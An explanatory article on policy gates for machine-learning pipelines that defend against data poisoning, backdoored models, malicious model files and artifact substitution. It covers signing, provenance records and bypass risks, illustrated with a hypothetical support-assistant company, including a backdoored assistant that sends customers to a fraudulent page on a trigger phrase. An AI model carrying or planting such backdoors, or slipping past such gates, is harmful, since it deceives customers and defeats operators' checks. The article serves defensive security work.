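# Policy gates in machine-learning pipelines: checking data, training runs and models for poisoning and backdoors

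## Software security gates and machine-learning pipelines

A policy gate is an automatic decision point in a machine-learning pipeline, the chain of steps that turns data into a working model. A dataset, training job or model passes the gate only if the required evidence exists and satisfies written rules. Organisations use these gates to block models that were trained on tampered data or tampered with directly. Software teams have used automatic checks on releases for years, and much of the tooling can be reused unchanged. Most of the difficulty arises because some of the assumptions behind software gates do not hold for trained models.

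### Security checks in software delivery

Many software teams now release small changes continually, where they used to work for months and release everything at once. In continuous integration (CI), developers frequently merge their changes into a shared body of code, and after each merge a server builds the program and tests it. In continuous delivery or deployment (CD), automated steps then package each version that passes and move it towards the machines that customers use. Together, these steps form a CI/CD pipeline. A guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Strategies for the Integration of Software Supply Chain Security* (Chandramouli, Kautz and Torres-Arias, 2024), describes the pipeline as a series of steps that consume artifacts and produce new ones. An artifact is any file or bundle that moves through the pipeline. For example, a build step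 takes source code and a compiler and produces a program, which is stored in a repository until the next step fetches it.

DevOps brought developers and the operations staff who run the software into one workflow, but at first a separate security team still inspected the finished product shortly before release. Developers who release several times a day cannot wait for that inspection. DevSecOps adds security to the shared workflow, and NIST's *DevSecOps Practices*, a draft guide open for comment until 9 November 2026, places it there from the start and in every phase. In practice, each proposed change triggers a round of checks. A scanner searches the code for dangerous patterns, another tool compares third-party libraries with lists of known vulnerabilities, and a policy check blocks the merge if no second developer has reviewed it. A failed check stops the change, and the policy gate developed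 from this mechanism.

Chandramouli and colleagues warn against automatic checks that flood developers with false positives, because people who receive too many false alerts stop reading them. If a gate blocks legitimate work every day, teams soon add a way to override it.

The pipeline also became a target, since an attacker who can alter a build system or a popular library reaches everybody who installs the result. Chandramouli and colleagues divide such a supply-chain attack into three stages: the attacker compromises an artifact, a step, or whoever performs the step; the change propagates down the chain; and the attacker exploits the target. In the Solorigate attack (the SolarWinds compromise of 2020), a single point of compromise delivered software to several government agencies. Such attacks usually travel through legitimate channels, such as software updates, which the victims trust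 without checking. The remedy in their guideline is to remove this implicit trust by recording where each artifact came from and who changed it, verifying the record, and using it in policy decisions. A company that downloads a model from the internet is exposed in the same way as those agencies, because it depends on a supply chain that others control.

### A support assistant, from download to retraining

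Machine-learning operations (MLOps), the counterpart of DevOps for models, is a repeatable process for building, deploying and monitoring them. *MLOps Overview* (2025), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, divides the field into data, software and the model.

A company might want a language model to draft replies to customer-support messages. Training one from scratch would cost far too much, so the company might download a model from a public hub, a website where anyone can publish models. It would then fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on the company's support records of past customer messages and staff replies.

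The pipeline begins with data ingestion, in which a nightly job copies closed tickets out of the help-desk system, removes names and card numbers, and saves the rest as a new version of the training dataset. A training job then loads the downloaded base model, the dataset and the training code. Over some hours, it adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes, and saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights. To evaluate the new model, the pipeline gives it tickets held back from training and compares its answers with the ones staff gave. A model that scores well enough enters the model registry as a candidate. The registry stores versioned models with their metadata and approval status. Promotion moves the candidate to the production stage, and deployment copies the production version onto the servers behind the support page.

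Monitoring starts once customers use the model. Suppose the company launches a new product. Customers now ask about things that no old ticket covers, and the model's answers get worse. Engineers use the term "drift" for this kind of change in the incoming data. The company retrains the model on newer tickets either when drift occurs or on a scheduled date, and the new model goes through the same evaluation, registry and deployment steps as the old one.

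*Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a white paper published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) in August 2025, divides the same loop into nine stages: planning and design, data engineering, experimentation, pipeline development and testing, continuous integration, continuous delivery or deployment, continuous training, model serving, and monitoring. Most of these map easily onto the support assistant. Experimentation, for example, is when the company's data scientists are still trying out base models and settings by hand. Unlike the simpler account, this scheme separates building the training pipeline from running it. The company writes, tests and deploys the pipeline as software, and the pipeline then produces models that the company also deploys. Anything planted in the training code therefore gets into every later model, so the company has to guard that code as well as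 the models.

### Why a trained model is harder to check than a program

People write every rule in an ordinary program, and a reviewer can ask them why. The support company's model instead learns its refund rule from a few thousand tickets in which staff granted or refused refunds. These tickets shape much of the model's behavior, as source code does in an ordinary program. Customers write half of every ticket, so any outsider with an email address can contribute to the training data.

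OpenSSF describes an insider who changes the proportions of the training data by editing the configuration file that sets how much comes from each source. The records are unchanged and each is acceptable on its own, but the model learns something different because the less reliable sources now have more weight. A check that examines only the records would not detect this change.

The company can print every number in the weights file, but a reviewer will learn almost nothing from them. Large language models have tens to hundreds of billions of parameters, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, and no single one corresponds to the refund rule. New versions are also hard to review, because a code change arrives as a short list of edits, while fine-tuning can shift all the numbers slightly. Security teams therefore use indirect methods, such as feeding the model hostile inputs or applying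 tools that try to explain its decisions. Testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, and OpenSSF rates current explanation tools as limited in their ability to reveal hidden backdoors.

A released program stays the same until the next release, but the support model changes whenever the company retrains it on new tickets, so each approval covers only the weights that were checked. OpenSSF warns of slow poisoning, in which manipulated data enters over many cycles and shifts the model a little each time, and of updates that come too quickly for manual review. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that teams update language models less often than classical ones, so the support company has more time for each check than a bank that retrains its fraud detector every night. The company still cannot rely on the software check of rebuilding a program from its source and comparing the files,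 because two runs of a training pipeline are unlikely to produce the same model. OpenSSF expects that tests of "approximate" reproduction will often have to do.

Many of the checks are therefore probabilistic. OpenSSF notes that such defences are weak against an adversary who can try many times. Suppose a check catches 90% of poisoned batches, the attempts are independent, and nobody investigates the blocked batches. The chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Investigating the blocked batches would reduce that chance, which is a good reason for a gate to keep them.

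### Four threats

People use "poisoning", "backdoor" and "compromised model" loosely, often for the same incident. They call for different checks, so the distinctions matter.

| Threat | What the attacker does | In the support company |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Inserts or alters training data in order to change what the model learns | Someone floods the help desk with false tickets, and the model learns wrong advice from them |
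| Backdoor | Gives the model hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger | The assistant answers normally until a message contains a certain phrase, and then sends the customer to a fraudulent page |
| Malicious code | Hides a program in a model file or in a software dependency | Loading the downloaded model starts a program that copies the ticket archive to an outside server |
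| Substitution | Swaps an approved artifact for another one | Someone with write access to the registry overwrites the production model after it has passed every test |

Poisoning is a method of attack and a backdoor is one possible result, but either can occur without the other. OpenSSF describes an attacker who adds forged examples to a spam filter's training data so that the filter lets malicious emails through. This is poisoning without a backdoor, since the attack needs no trigger. An attacker can also create a backdoor without changing the training data, either by writing it into the weights while the pipeline packages the model for deployment or by building hidden layers into the model's architecture.

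The support company should worry most about downloading an already backdoored model from a public hub. OpenSSF lists this among its attack scenarios and warns that such backdoors can persist through later retraining. The publisher may have poisoned the original training data, or somebody may have edited the weights afterwards. In either case, inspecting the company's own tickets more carefully will not help, because the backdoor did not come from them.

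Malicious code acts on the computer, and the model may still answer normally. In one scenario in the OpenSSF paper, a data scientist installs an altered charting library to follow the training run, and the library secretly sends the training data elsewhere. This threat has long been familiar in software security, and TechTarget's *MLSecOps* recommends scanning downloaded models for malicious content much as developers scan code. But a scanner that looks for executable code will pass a backdoored model whose file contains only numbers.

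In a substitution, the servers run a different model file from the one that was tested, so the approved model needs no flaw. The replacement might contain a backdoor, or it might be a legitimate older version with a known weakness. Of the four threats, this one has the most straightforward defense, because a gate can use a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file it is about to deploy is the one somebody approved. Mismatched permissions often make a swap possible. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance describes a user who has few rights in the data storage system but wide rights in the CI/CD platform, and can manipulate deployments from there.

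Real attacks can combine all of these. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on machine-learning pipelines, notes that a single misconfiguration can lead to stolen credentials and poisoned training data. An intruder who gets in through a bad library may well go on to reach the model registry.

### Where the software tools run out

OpenSSF matched existing software tools to its nine stages. Some are its own projects, such as Sigstore, which signs artifacts, and Scorecard, which rates how carefully developers maintain a project's code. Others come from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, including Dependency-Check, which searches third-party libraries for known vulnerabilities. These tools still work on the parts of the pipeline that are ordinary software. According to the paper, several of them "fall short" on model weights, the provenance of training data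 and adversarial robustness, which is a model's ability to behave properly when someone crafts the input to mislead it.

Source-code scanners have a similar limitation. They can flag a dangerous function call or an overly broad file permission in the training script, but not an evaluation script that tests too little for its results to be meaningful. The support company could pass every check in its inherited pipeline without learning anything about the downloaded weights or the tickets.

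This finding is the judgement of practitioners, mainly from Dell and Ericsson, and the paper reports no trial of the tools against actual attacks. The paper also deals mainly with classical machine learning rather than language models. It seems too harsh on CycloneDX, a format for listing a product's components. It says CycloneDX does not yet cover key parts of a machine-learning pipeline, but its reference list quotes the project's own description, which includes a format for AI and machine learning. The paper also names newer tools built for machine learning, including ModelScan for checking model files and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for testing models under attack. The gap is therefore in the tools that teams inherit from software security, and newer tools might fill part of it.

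Even so, the central claim seems right, because it follows from what the older tools examine. A program that checks library versions against a list of vulnerabilities has no such list for weight files. The same Cloud Security Alliance article makes a similar point about traditional vulnerability scanners, which were designed for conventional software. Practitioners are still working out which threats to list. The Alliance kept its *MLOps Threat Model* open for review until 17 April 2026 and asked reviewers to add rows for anything it had missed.

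## What a policy gate is and how it decides

A policy gate allows, quarantines or blocks an artifact or a job by applying written rules to evidence about it. A quarantined artifact stays outside trusted environments until someone supplies the missing evidence or decides what to do with it. Because the rules are written in advance, the same evidence should always lead to the same outcome. The artifact also has to wait for that outcome, and many things that people call gates don't make it wait.

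### Checks, monitors and reviews

A check only produces a result. The support company's scanner might search a downloaded model file for executable code and find none, but it does nothing to the file. A monitor reports after the fact, for example by counting how many customers have asked for a human since the last release. A review is a person's judgement, as when a security engineer looks up a model's publisher and decides whether to trust it.

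A gate can use all of these as evidence. In the design described in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026), controls examine a proposed release and produce evidence records, but only the gate decides whether to release. A planner chooses which controls to rerun after a change. The gate never reads the planner's output, so a faulty planner can waste computing time or delay a release, but it cannot cause the release of a model that lacks a valid record for a mandatory control.

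Suppose a scan runs on every new model, and a failure sends a message to the security team while the model continues to production. This is a check with a notification. It becomes a gate only when the pipeline waits for the result and stops a model that fails. The difference can be hard to see from the settings page. GitHub, the code-hosting platform, treats a skipped check as satisfying a requirement, so a required scan may act as a gate only when it actually runs.

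A gate with an administrator override can still count as a gate, in practice, if every route to production is subject to its rules. If the administrator can copy a model straight into production, the gate does not restrict that account or anyone who steals its password. But if the rules name who may override them, require a reason and record the override, the gate still makes the decision, and the administrator's approval is one more piece of evidence.

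### One decision, step by step

When the support company retrains its assistant and wants to promote the new version, the gate first identifies the model file by computing a digest, a cryptographic hash of the file's bytes. A name such as "support-assistant, latest" is not a reliable identifier, because anyone with write access to the registry can attach it to another file. The deployment step must later fetch the model by the same digest, so that the file can't be swapped after approval.

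Next, the gate collects claims, which are statements about the artifact. One claim might be that the training job used version 41 of the ticket dataset. Ideally each claim is an attestation, meaning that it is signed, machine-readable and bound to the digest.

The gate then verifies the evidence for the claims. A valid signature is necessary but not sufficient. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a proposal from the software company JFrog for recording the work of AI agents, points out that a signature shows who produced a statement and that nobody has altered it since. The statement may still be false or leave out something important.

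Mukhopadhyay and Nalla therefore set six conditions for a valid evidence record:

- The policy authorises the signer for that particular control.
- The record refers to the current version of the control's requirements.
- It refers to the same deployment context, which includes the intended use and risk level.
- The digests of everything the control was supposed to read match the candidate.
- The record has not expired.
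- The result is a pass.

For example, a test of last month's weights fails the digest condition, and a test that the model's own developers signed fails the signer condition.

They built a gate that applies these conditions and tested it against nine manipulations or faults, of which it blocked eight. A gate that checked whether signatures were valid, but not who made them or for which version, blocked three. A gate that approved a release whenever every scheduled job had passed, as many CI pipelines do, blocked one. Because they designed both the gate and the scenarios, these results show that the conditions work as intended but are little evidence of how often a real attacker would succeed.

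All three gates missed a dependency that the policy did not list. The support company's evaluation script might import a helper file that decides which answers count as correct. If the policy does not list that file, someone can change it and the old test result will still look valid. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla measured how common such gaps are by replaying 38,083 code changes from 714 public pipelines that use DVC, a tool for versioning data and pipeline steps. Reusing results according to the declared dependencies avoided 83.4% of step executions. But in 3.3% of the changes, this method reused a result even though imported code or configuration had changed, and this happened at least once in 31% of the pipelines. They examined 40 of these events by hand and confirmed the undeclared dependency in 36.

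Public repositories may be less tidy than a bank's pipeline, but stale reuse is evidently common and can happen without an attacker. Automatically adding each step's imported code to its dependencies cut stale reuse to 0.4% of changes and still avoided 81.6% of executions. Spot checks are less effective. If a team reruns a random fraction ρ of reused controls, a faulty declaration that matters in n releases goes unnoticed with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ, which is about 12% with 10% reruns and 20 releases.

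Once the gate has valid evidence, it evaluates the rules and allows, quarantines or blocks the model. It then records the model's digest, the policy version, the evidence and the reason for the outcome. If the company learns months later that its base model had a backdoor, it can search these records for every model built on that base.

### Policy engines and a short rule

With policy as code, teams write their rules in a machine-readable language, keep them under version control, and have a program called a policy engine evaluate them. If they wrote the rules into deployment scripts instead, each pipeline would have its own copy and the copies would come to differ. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a widely used engine whose rules are written in a language called Rego. As Kainan and Hershman explain, OPA separates the decision from its enforcement. The pipeline sends OPA structured data and OPA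 returns a decision, but the pipeline has to enforce it, so a deployment script that ignores a decision to block a model will still deploy it.

A rule for the support assistant might look like this in Rego:

```rego
package promotion

default decision := "quarantine"

decision := "block" if input.scan.malicious_files > 0

decision := "allow" if {
    input.scan.malicious_files == 0
    input.scan.digest == input.model.digest
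    input.signature.valid == true
    input.signature.signer == "training-pipeline"
}
```

Here "input" is the data from the pipeline. The engine returns "allow" only if all four lines in the last block hold. If nobody scanned the model, neither comparison with the number of malicious files succeeds, and the engine falls back on "quarantine". The opposite rule, "allow the model unless the scan reports malware", would admit every model that nobody had scanned.

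Larger policies contain rules that contradict each other. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a design for controlling the actions of AI agents, resolves this by letting a rule that denies an action override any rule that allows it. An engine that applied the first matching rule could change its decisions if someone reordered the rules.

Policy engines are good at comparing fields, such as confirming that a test score exceeds 0.95 or that the list of approvers contains a certain name, but they cannot determine whether the test was any good or whether a change meets a written requirement. Someone has to answer those questions first, by running a check or asking a reviewer, and record the answers as fields. The quality of the gate's decision is limited by the quality of that check or review.

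### A promotion gate for language models

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) is the most direct proposal for a gate against the threats in the previous section. It would put a gate before every trusted environment, including the one where a company fine-tunes a downloaded model. The paper starts from the premise that statements about a model's data, code and scan results are usually in documents that aren't tied to the model file. It divides the claims it calls for into training claims, which describe how the artifact was produced, and release claims, which limit how others may use it.

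| Type | Claim | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Data lineage | Datasets, their versions or digests, and how the run sampled from them |
| Training | Code lineage | Training scripts, configuration and code versions |
| Training | Dependencies and environment | Exact library versions and the digest of the container image |
| Training | Hyperparameters | Settings such as the learning rate, batch size and random seeds |
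| Training | Compute context | Type of accelerator chip, with driver and toolchain versions |
| Training | Run metadata | Start and end times, a checksum of the logs, and digests of the outputs |
| Release | Identity | Name, version and digest, and optionally the signer |
| Release | Format | Use of safe file formats, and a list of forbidden ones |
| Release | Embedded code | Whether the artifact contains custom code, converters or loaders |
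| Release | Scan results | Summaries of static scans, with tool versions |
| Release | Evaluation summary | Results of minimal tests, with their hashes |
| Release | Deployment requirements | Permissions for the network, file system and graphics processors |

The data-lineage claim includes the sampling policy, which a rule could compare with the approved policy. This comparison would help against the insider who changes only the proportions of the training data.

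The gate checks an artifact's format and enforces safe loading, verifies signatures and provenance (the record of where the artifact came from and how it was made) when these are present, and scans software packages and the parts of model files that could run code. For high-risk artifacts, it can also use signals from tools that monitor a program as it runs. Tan and colleagues do not expect most public models to have signed provenance. Without it, the gate relies on safe loading and scanning, and quarantines the artifact if the evidence is insufficient. Even approved artifacts run with few permissions and limited network access, in case the gate was wrong.

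The situation in their worked example could easily arise at the support company. A team downloads a checkpoint and its tokenizer, the component that splits text into units for the model, from a public hub. The files have no named signer, and their format allows code to run during loading. The gate applies its format rule, scans the embedded scripts and quarantines the files. The audit record lists the missing claims, the scan findings and possible fixes, such as repackaging the model in an allowed format or supplying provenance. If the company has a sandbox (an isolated test environment), it can load the model there, and unexpected processes or outgoing connections would change the decision from quarantine to block.

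Quarantine seems the right default here, since many honest publishers use old formats and don't sign their models. The company should ask for both repackaging and a signature, because repackaging removes the code but leaves any backdoor in the weights, and a signature does not make an unsafe format safe to load. Tan and colleagues accept that static analysis cannot fully detect subtle backdoors, and suggest extra tests and closer attention to the riskiest models.

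This is a position paper with an evaluation plan and no results. It proposes testing the gate on a compromised package, a collection of malicious files from the Hugging Face hub, and deliberately backdoored checkpoints. The tests would measure delay, false positives, and how often teams ask for exceptions. They would also measure coverage as the share of attack steps at which at least one rule fires. A gate that flagged everything would score 100% on coverage, so the false-positive rate on clean artifacts will matter just as much.

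### When evidence is missing or the gate breaks

A fail-closed gate withholds approval when evidence is missing or the gate itself stops working, while a fail-open gate lets the artifact through. The argument for failing closed is that an attacker who cannot forge a signature can leave it out, so if missing evidence counts as a pass, the other rules stop only careless attackers.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, describes a fail-closed design by Butt, Iqbal and Arshad. The design evaluates rules at data preparation, training, validation, release and operation, and a model moves on only when the required evidence satisfies the rules for that stage. A tampered dataset could therefore stop the process before the company pays for a training run. The pipeline keeps the results of each evaluation as signed evidence.

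A gate can also end up allowing everything almost by accident. *NovaFabric* (2026), a tool that records what AI agents do, uses OPA for its policy gates. If OPA is not installed, the tool prints a warning and allows every request, so that developers can still work on their own machines. The one exception is that a single person cannot promote something into production until OPA is installed. This is a sensible compromise for a laptop, but a regulated company has to notice the warning and treat it as a configuration error.

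Failing closed also has drawbacks. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tested a rule that reran every step whenever a changed file was not listed as a dependency of any step. It avoided 45.3% of executions, compared with 83.4% for ordinary reuse, so the pipeline ran more than three times as many steps. An outage of the policy engine could delay an urgent fix. The support company can reduce that risk by keeping the last approved version ready, with its digest and approval record, so that engineers can return to it without a new decision.

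A gate is also more useful if it distinguishes a lack of evidence from bad evidence. *RAGWarrant* (2026), a design for handling updates to systems that look up documents before answering, has four outcomes. It promotes a change when the evidence supports it, rejects it when the evidence favours the existing version, and returns "inconclusive" when, for instance, the sample was too small. It blocks changes that nobody can evaluate safely, such as those with missing provenance, regardless of any cost savings. A team that sees "inconclusive" knows to run more tests, but if it saw only "failed", it might look for a fault in the model.

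### Uniform rules or rules graded by risk

The simplest policy applies the same rules to every model. It is easy to understand, and nobody has to argue about which category a model belongs to. But requiring full provenance and two human approvals for an internal experiment will annoy data scientists and add little protection.

The review by Nirujan and colleagues describes an alternative by Eraganeni, in which the requirements depend on a model's assessed risk. High-risk deployments need fairness evaluation, explainability checks and human approval, while low-risk ones go through a lighter process. *VeriWeave Govern* also varies its decisions, allowing a low-risk action that comes with current, signed evidence but sending the same action to a human reviewer when the evidence is missing.

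Graded rules give people an incentive to classify everything as low-risk. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla address this by making the risk classification a separate control, with its own authorised signer and a digest of the deployment context. Suppose the support assistant starts by drafting replies that staff check, and the company later lets it issue refunds. The old classification no longer matches the intended use, so the gate holds the model until someone reassesses it.

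Grading requirements by risk makes most sense for evidence that takes a long time to produce, such as a lengthy robustness test or an expert review. Digests, signatures and malware scans take little time per model, and a malicious file in even a low-risk experiment can steal credentials for the model registry. The support company would benefit from requiring these checks for every model and grading the other requirements by risk.

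### Delays, exceptions and bypasses

Strict gates are attractive when a poisoned model can reach customers within an hour of training. A gate works at night, applies the same rule to staff at every level, and stops a model before it does harm, whereas a monitor can only report the harm afterwards.

One objection to policy gates, also raised against software checks, is that people will bypass them. Suppose one in a thousand artifacts is malicious, and the gate catches it but also holds 5% of the clean ones. Staff will then investigate about 50 false alarms for each real attack. They may start approving quarantined models without reviewing them, or use a storage bucket that the gate does not cover. Nirujan and colleagues report that in monitoring, repeated alerts that call for no action can lead teams to ignore or disable the system. Their evidence concerns drift alarms, but a gate that blocks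 work seems likely to irritate people more than an alarm that only interrupts it.

Defenders of strict gates can answer that most of the pressure to evade them comes from badly designed refusals. With quarantine, the gate keeps the artifact and reports what is missing, so an honest developer can supply it instead of evading the gate. Tan and colleagues plan to measure what proportion of quarantine records contain guidance people can act on, which is a good test of whether this works.

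Some work will still need an exception. A safe exception covers one digest and one rule, records a reason and an approver, and expires on a fixed date. If the support company must deploy an unsigned model over a holiday weekend, it can allow that file for seven days, after which the gate will block new deployments of it. An exception for "all models from the research team" with no end date soon replaces the policy in practice. *VeriWeave Govern* also requires two people to change the policies themselves, because someone who could quietly edit the rules could bypass the exception process.

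Overrides should go into the same records as ordinary decisions. If teams override one rule thirty times in a month, the rule is probably wrong or the evidence it requires is too hard to produce, and the security team can fix either problem. This reply makes good engineering sense, but it still lacks a trial comparing how often teams bypass gates with and without these measures.

### What the SecMLOps case study measured

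Measurements are scarce in this field. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports some to support a framework that assigns security tasks to eight roles across the life of a model. Its case study is a system that detects pedestrians in street images, with 2,975 images for training and 500 for validation. The system's policy includes several rules that a gate could apply. Under one, new data is quarantined if it deviates too far from a reference set of verified clean samples, which must equal at least 10% of the training data. Under another, a data scientist and a security engineer must both approve each retrained model.

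The experiments, however, tested four techniques that make a model harder to attack, applied before, during and after training. The main measure was the miss rate, roughly the share of pedestrians that the system fails to detect, averaged over several levels of false alarms. When the attack poisoned about 10% of the labels, the defences reduced the miss rate from 21.7% to 12.8%. Under one standard attack that slightly alters images to mislead the model, they reduced it from 35.6% to 14.9%. On clean data, the defences raised the miss rate from 9.9% to 11.4%. They also increased the time to process an image from 39 to 47 milliseconds.

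These figures are useful for judging the trade-offs of hardening a model, but they do not measure how often a gate would have stopped a poisoned dataset or held up a clean one, because the experiments included no gate decisions. The four techniques also contributed unequally to the gains. Zhang and colleagues found that the defences applied during training sometimes matched or beat the full combination.

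The results do allow a small test of one of their rules, which requires a model to keep at least 80% of its baseline performance under attack. With the defences in place, the system detects about 85% of pedestrians under the image attack just mentioned, down from a baseline of 89%. It therefore keeps 96% of its baseline detection rate and passes. But an engineer who used the miss rate instead would compare 11.4% with 14.9%, get 77%, and block the same model. The rule does not specify a measure, so an engineer would have to choose one before a policy engine could apply it.

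## Signatures, provenance records and bills of materials

The sample Rego rule let the support assistant into production only if the training pipeline had signed it. A signature identifies who approved the exact bytes of a file. A gate can also require a provenance record, which describes how the file was made, and a bill of materials, which lists what the file contains. A model's bill of materials may include the datasets, the base model and their licences.

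Any of these records can be valid while the others are missing. A publisher can sign a model without disclosing what data went into it. An unsigned list of datasets may be accurate, but anyone could have written it. None of the records shows the route an artifact took. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that a publisher who uploads one signed package to two registries gets identical signatures, so the signature doesn't reveal which registry a copy came from. This matters little to the support company, because the same bytes behave the same way wherever it downloaded them.

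### Signing a model, step by step

A downloaded model is usually a folder of weights, configuration files and a tokenizer. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes how to sign and check one:

1. The signing tool computes a digest of every file in the folder.
2. It lists the file paths and digests in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature as a separate file, which leaves the model files unchanged.
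4. If the signer uses Sigstore, the tool also enters the signature in a public log.
5. Whoever receives the model checks that the expected signer signed the manifest, computes the digests again and compares them with the manifest.

Red Hat's worked example uses a small IBM language model. The check passes on the original folder and fails after a configuration file is deleted, even though the weights are intact.

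The manifest avoids two problems. If publishers signed each file separately, someone could combine files from different versions and every signature would still be valid. If they signed the whole folder as one block, a user who needed a single file would have to download and check everything. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), adds that a tool can hash the files in parallel, which saves time on large models.

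A signature does not protect files outside its manifest. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers often sign only the weights, which leaves templates and configuration open to later changes, and signing the whole bundle covers those files too.

An insider could alter a model after training but before the company publishes it, so CoSAI recommends signing it as early as possible. For the same reason, it recommends checking the signature both after the download and immediately before a server loads the model.

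### Keys and short-lived identities

In the older method of signing, the company signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and everyone else checks the signature with the matching public key. The method needs no outside service, but anyone who steals the private key can sign malicious models in the company's name until somebody notices.

Sigstore replaces a long-lived signing key with a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process. The training job presents a token that proves its identity to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, which issues a certificate for that identity. The job then signs the manifest, and the signature and certificate go into Rekor, a log that accepts new entries but no deletions. With proof of the log entry, users can verify the signature after the certificate has expired.

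The signing identity can belong to a person or an automated job. For a job on GitHub, it includes the repository, workflow file and branch, according to the documentation for Sigstore's signing library, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). The support company can therefore require a signature from its reviewed training workflow and reject one from an engineer's own account. Whoever verifies the model has to specify the expected identity and the provider that confirms it. A gate that accepted any valid Sigstore signature would also accept a backdoored model that an attacker signed under their own name.

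Sigstore presents the log as protection against a rogue insider who signs models in the company's name without permission. The log makes such a signature visible but doesn't prevent it, so a company that never checks the log gets little protection from it. Signers should watch for unexpected entries, according to the library's documentation. The library also works with private Sigstore instances, which would suit a company that doesn't want its signing activity in a public log.

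### The OpenSSF specification and its users

The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) defines a common format for these signatures. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of its library on 4 April. The written specification followed in June, when *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) described a single signature file that works with ordinary keys, company certificates or Sigstore.

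The library's package page classes version 1.1.1, released in October 2025, as alpha, although the library was labelled "stable" at launch. The package index PyPI lists a Red Hat build from April 2026 as a technology preview. Because the library is still young, a company whose gate depends on it should probably pin the version it uses and test each upgrade.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its catalogue of models and software, since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs each model just before publication, and users check the signature against NVIDIA's public certificate. The catalogue's copy of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, has the "signed" badge. That signature shows that NVIDIA published these files, but not what happened to them earlier. Users who follow NVIDIA's instructions also download the certificate from an NGC address,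 so an intruder who controlled that service could replace the model and the certificate together. A cautious company would save the certificate once and reuse it.

Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, has gone less far. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) speaks of integrating OMS into Kaggle but describes only an experiment with a prototype, in which authors upload models as usual and the hub automatically signs each one with the uploader's identity. This is convenient and would expose a fake account claiming to be Meta. But because the hub signs the model only at upload, the signature would not reveal changes made between training and uploading.

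Publishers have adopted signing faster than users have adopted signature checking. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking remains a manual step when servers download models, although Red Hat ships a tool that does it inside a cluster.

### Provenance records and the SLSA levels

A provenance record needs a format that a policy engine can read, and in-toto, a framework for signed statements about artifacts, supplies one. An in-toto attestation has a subject, which identifies the artifact by its digest, and a predicate, which contains the claim. A separate field gives the type of claim, so that a gate doesn't mistake a test report for a training record. A simplified record for the support assistant might look like this, with shortened digests:

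```json
{
  "subject": {"name": "support-assistant", "digest": "sha256:9f2c..."},
  "predicateType": "training-provenance",
  "predicate": {
    "builder": "company-training-service",
    "script": {"name": "finetune.py", "digest": "sha256:40aa..."},
    "parameters": {"epochs": 3, "seed": 17},
    "inputs": [
      {"name": "tickets-v41", "digest": "sha256:71be..."},
      {"name": "base-model", "digest": "sha256:c0d4..."}
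    ]
  }
}
```

The manifest in an OMS signature is an in-toto statement as well, so the same tools can read both.

How far a gate should rely on such a record depends on who could have written it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades build platforms on this. Google (2023) argued that a training run can count as a "build", which would let companies apply the same levels to models. The levels below come from *Build*, part of version 1.2 of the SLSA specification. They were designed for software packages, so the third column applies them to the support company's training job by analogy.

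| Build level | Requirement | What a training platform would have to do | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Nothing: an engineer trains the model on a workstation and copies it to the registry | None |
| L1 | The platform automatically records how it made the artifact | Record the platform, the training process, and main inputs such as the ticket dataset and base model | Catches mistakes, but is easy to forge |
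| L2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record | Run the job on a managed service that signs the record itself | Prevents tampering after the run |
| L3 | The platform isolates runs and protects its signing secrets | Keep the signing key away from the training script, and stop one job from affecting another | Prevents tampering during the run |

Older documents refer to a Level 4, which belonged to a numbering that SLSA dropped in version 1.0.

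The difference between L2 and L3 matters a great deal for machine learning because training scripts load many third-party libraries. On an L2 platform, a library like the altered charting tool in the OpenSSF scenario might be able to read the signing key and forge records for other models. L3 prevents this by keeping the key out of the training script's reach. A team whose jobs share a writable cache of processed tickets would also have trouble meeting L3, because one job could change another's training data. According to SLSA, L3 usually requires significant changes to existing build platforms, so a small company would more realistically rent a compliant service than build one.

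An L3 record of the support company's training job can be trusted to identify version 41 of the tickets as the training data, but the level doesn't indicate whether that version was fit to train on.

### Bills of materials

The main formats for bills of materials are CycloneDX, whose machine-learning version is ML-BOM, and SPDX, an international standard from the Linux Foundation. CoSAI lists SPDX among the emerging standards for AI artifacts. For the support assistant, a bill of materials could list the base model, ticket dataset, tokenizer and software libraries, with the licence for each. A gate could then block a model whose base has a non-commercial licence, or find every model that contains a library with a newly discovered flaw.

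A bill of materials can serve as evidence only if it is signed and includes the digest of the model it describes. Some publishers will refuse to disclose their data. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) explores how Sigstore could help such publishers prove properties of their datasets.

Many people run a quantized model, a compressed copy that stores each weight with fewer bits. Third parties often make these copies, and a signature on the original weights does not cover them. The third party can sign the compressed file, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that this signature shows only who made the file, and that someone who planted a backdoor during compression could sign it just as validly.

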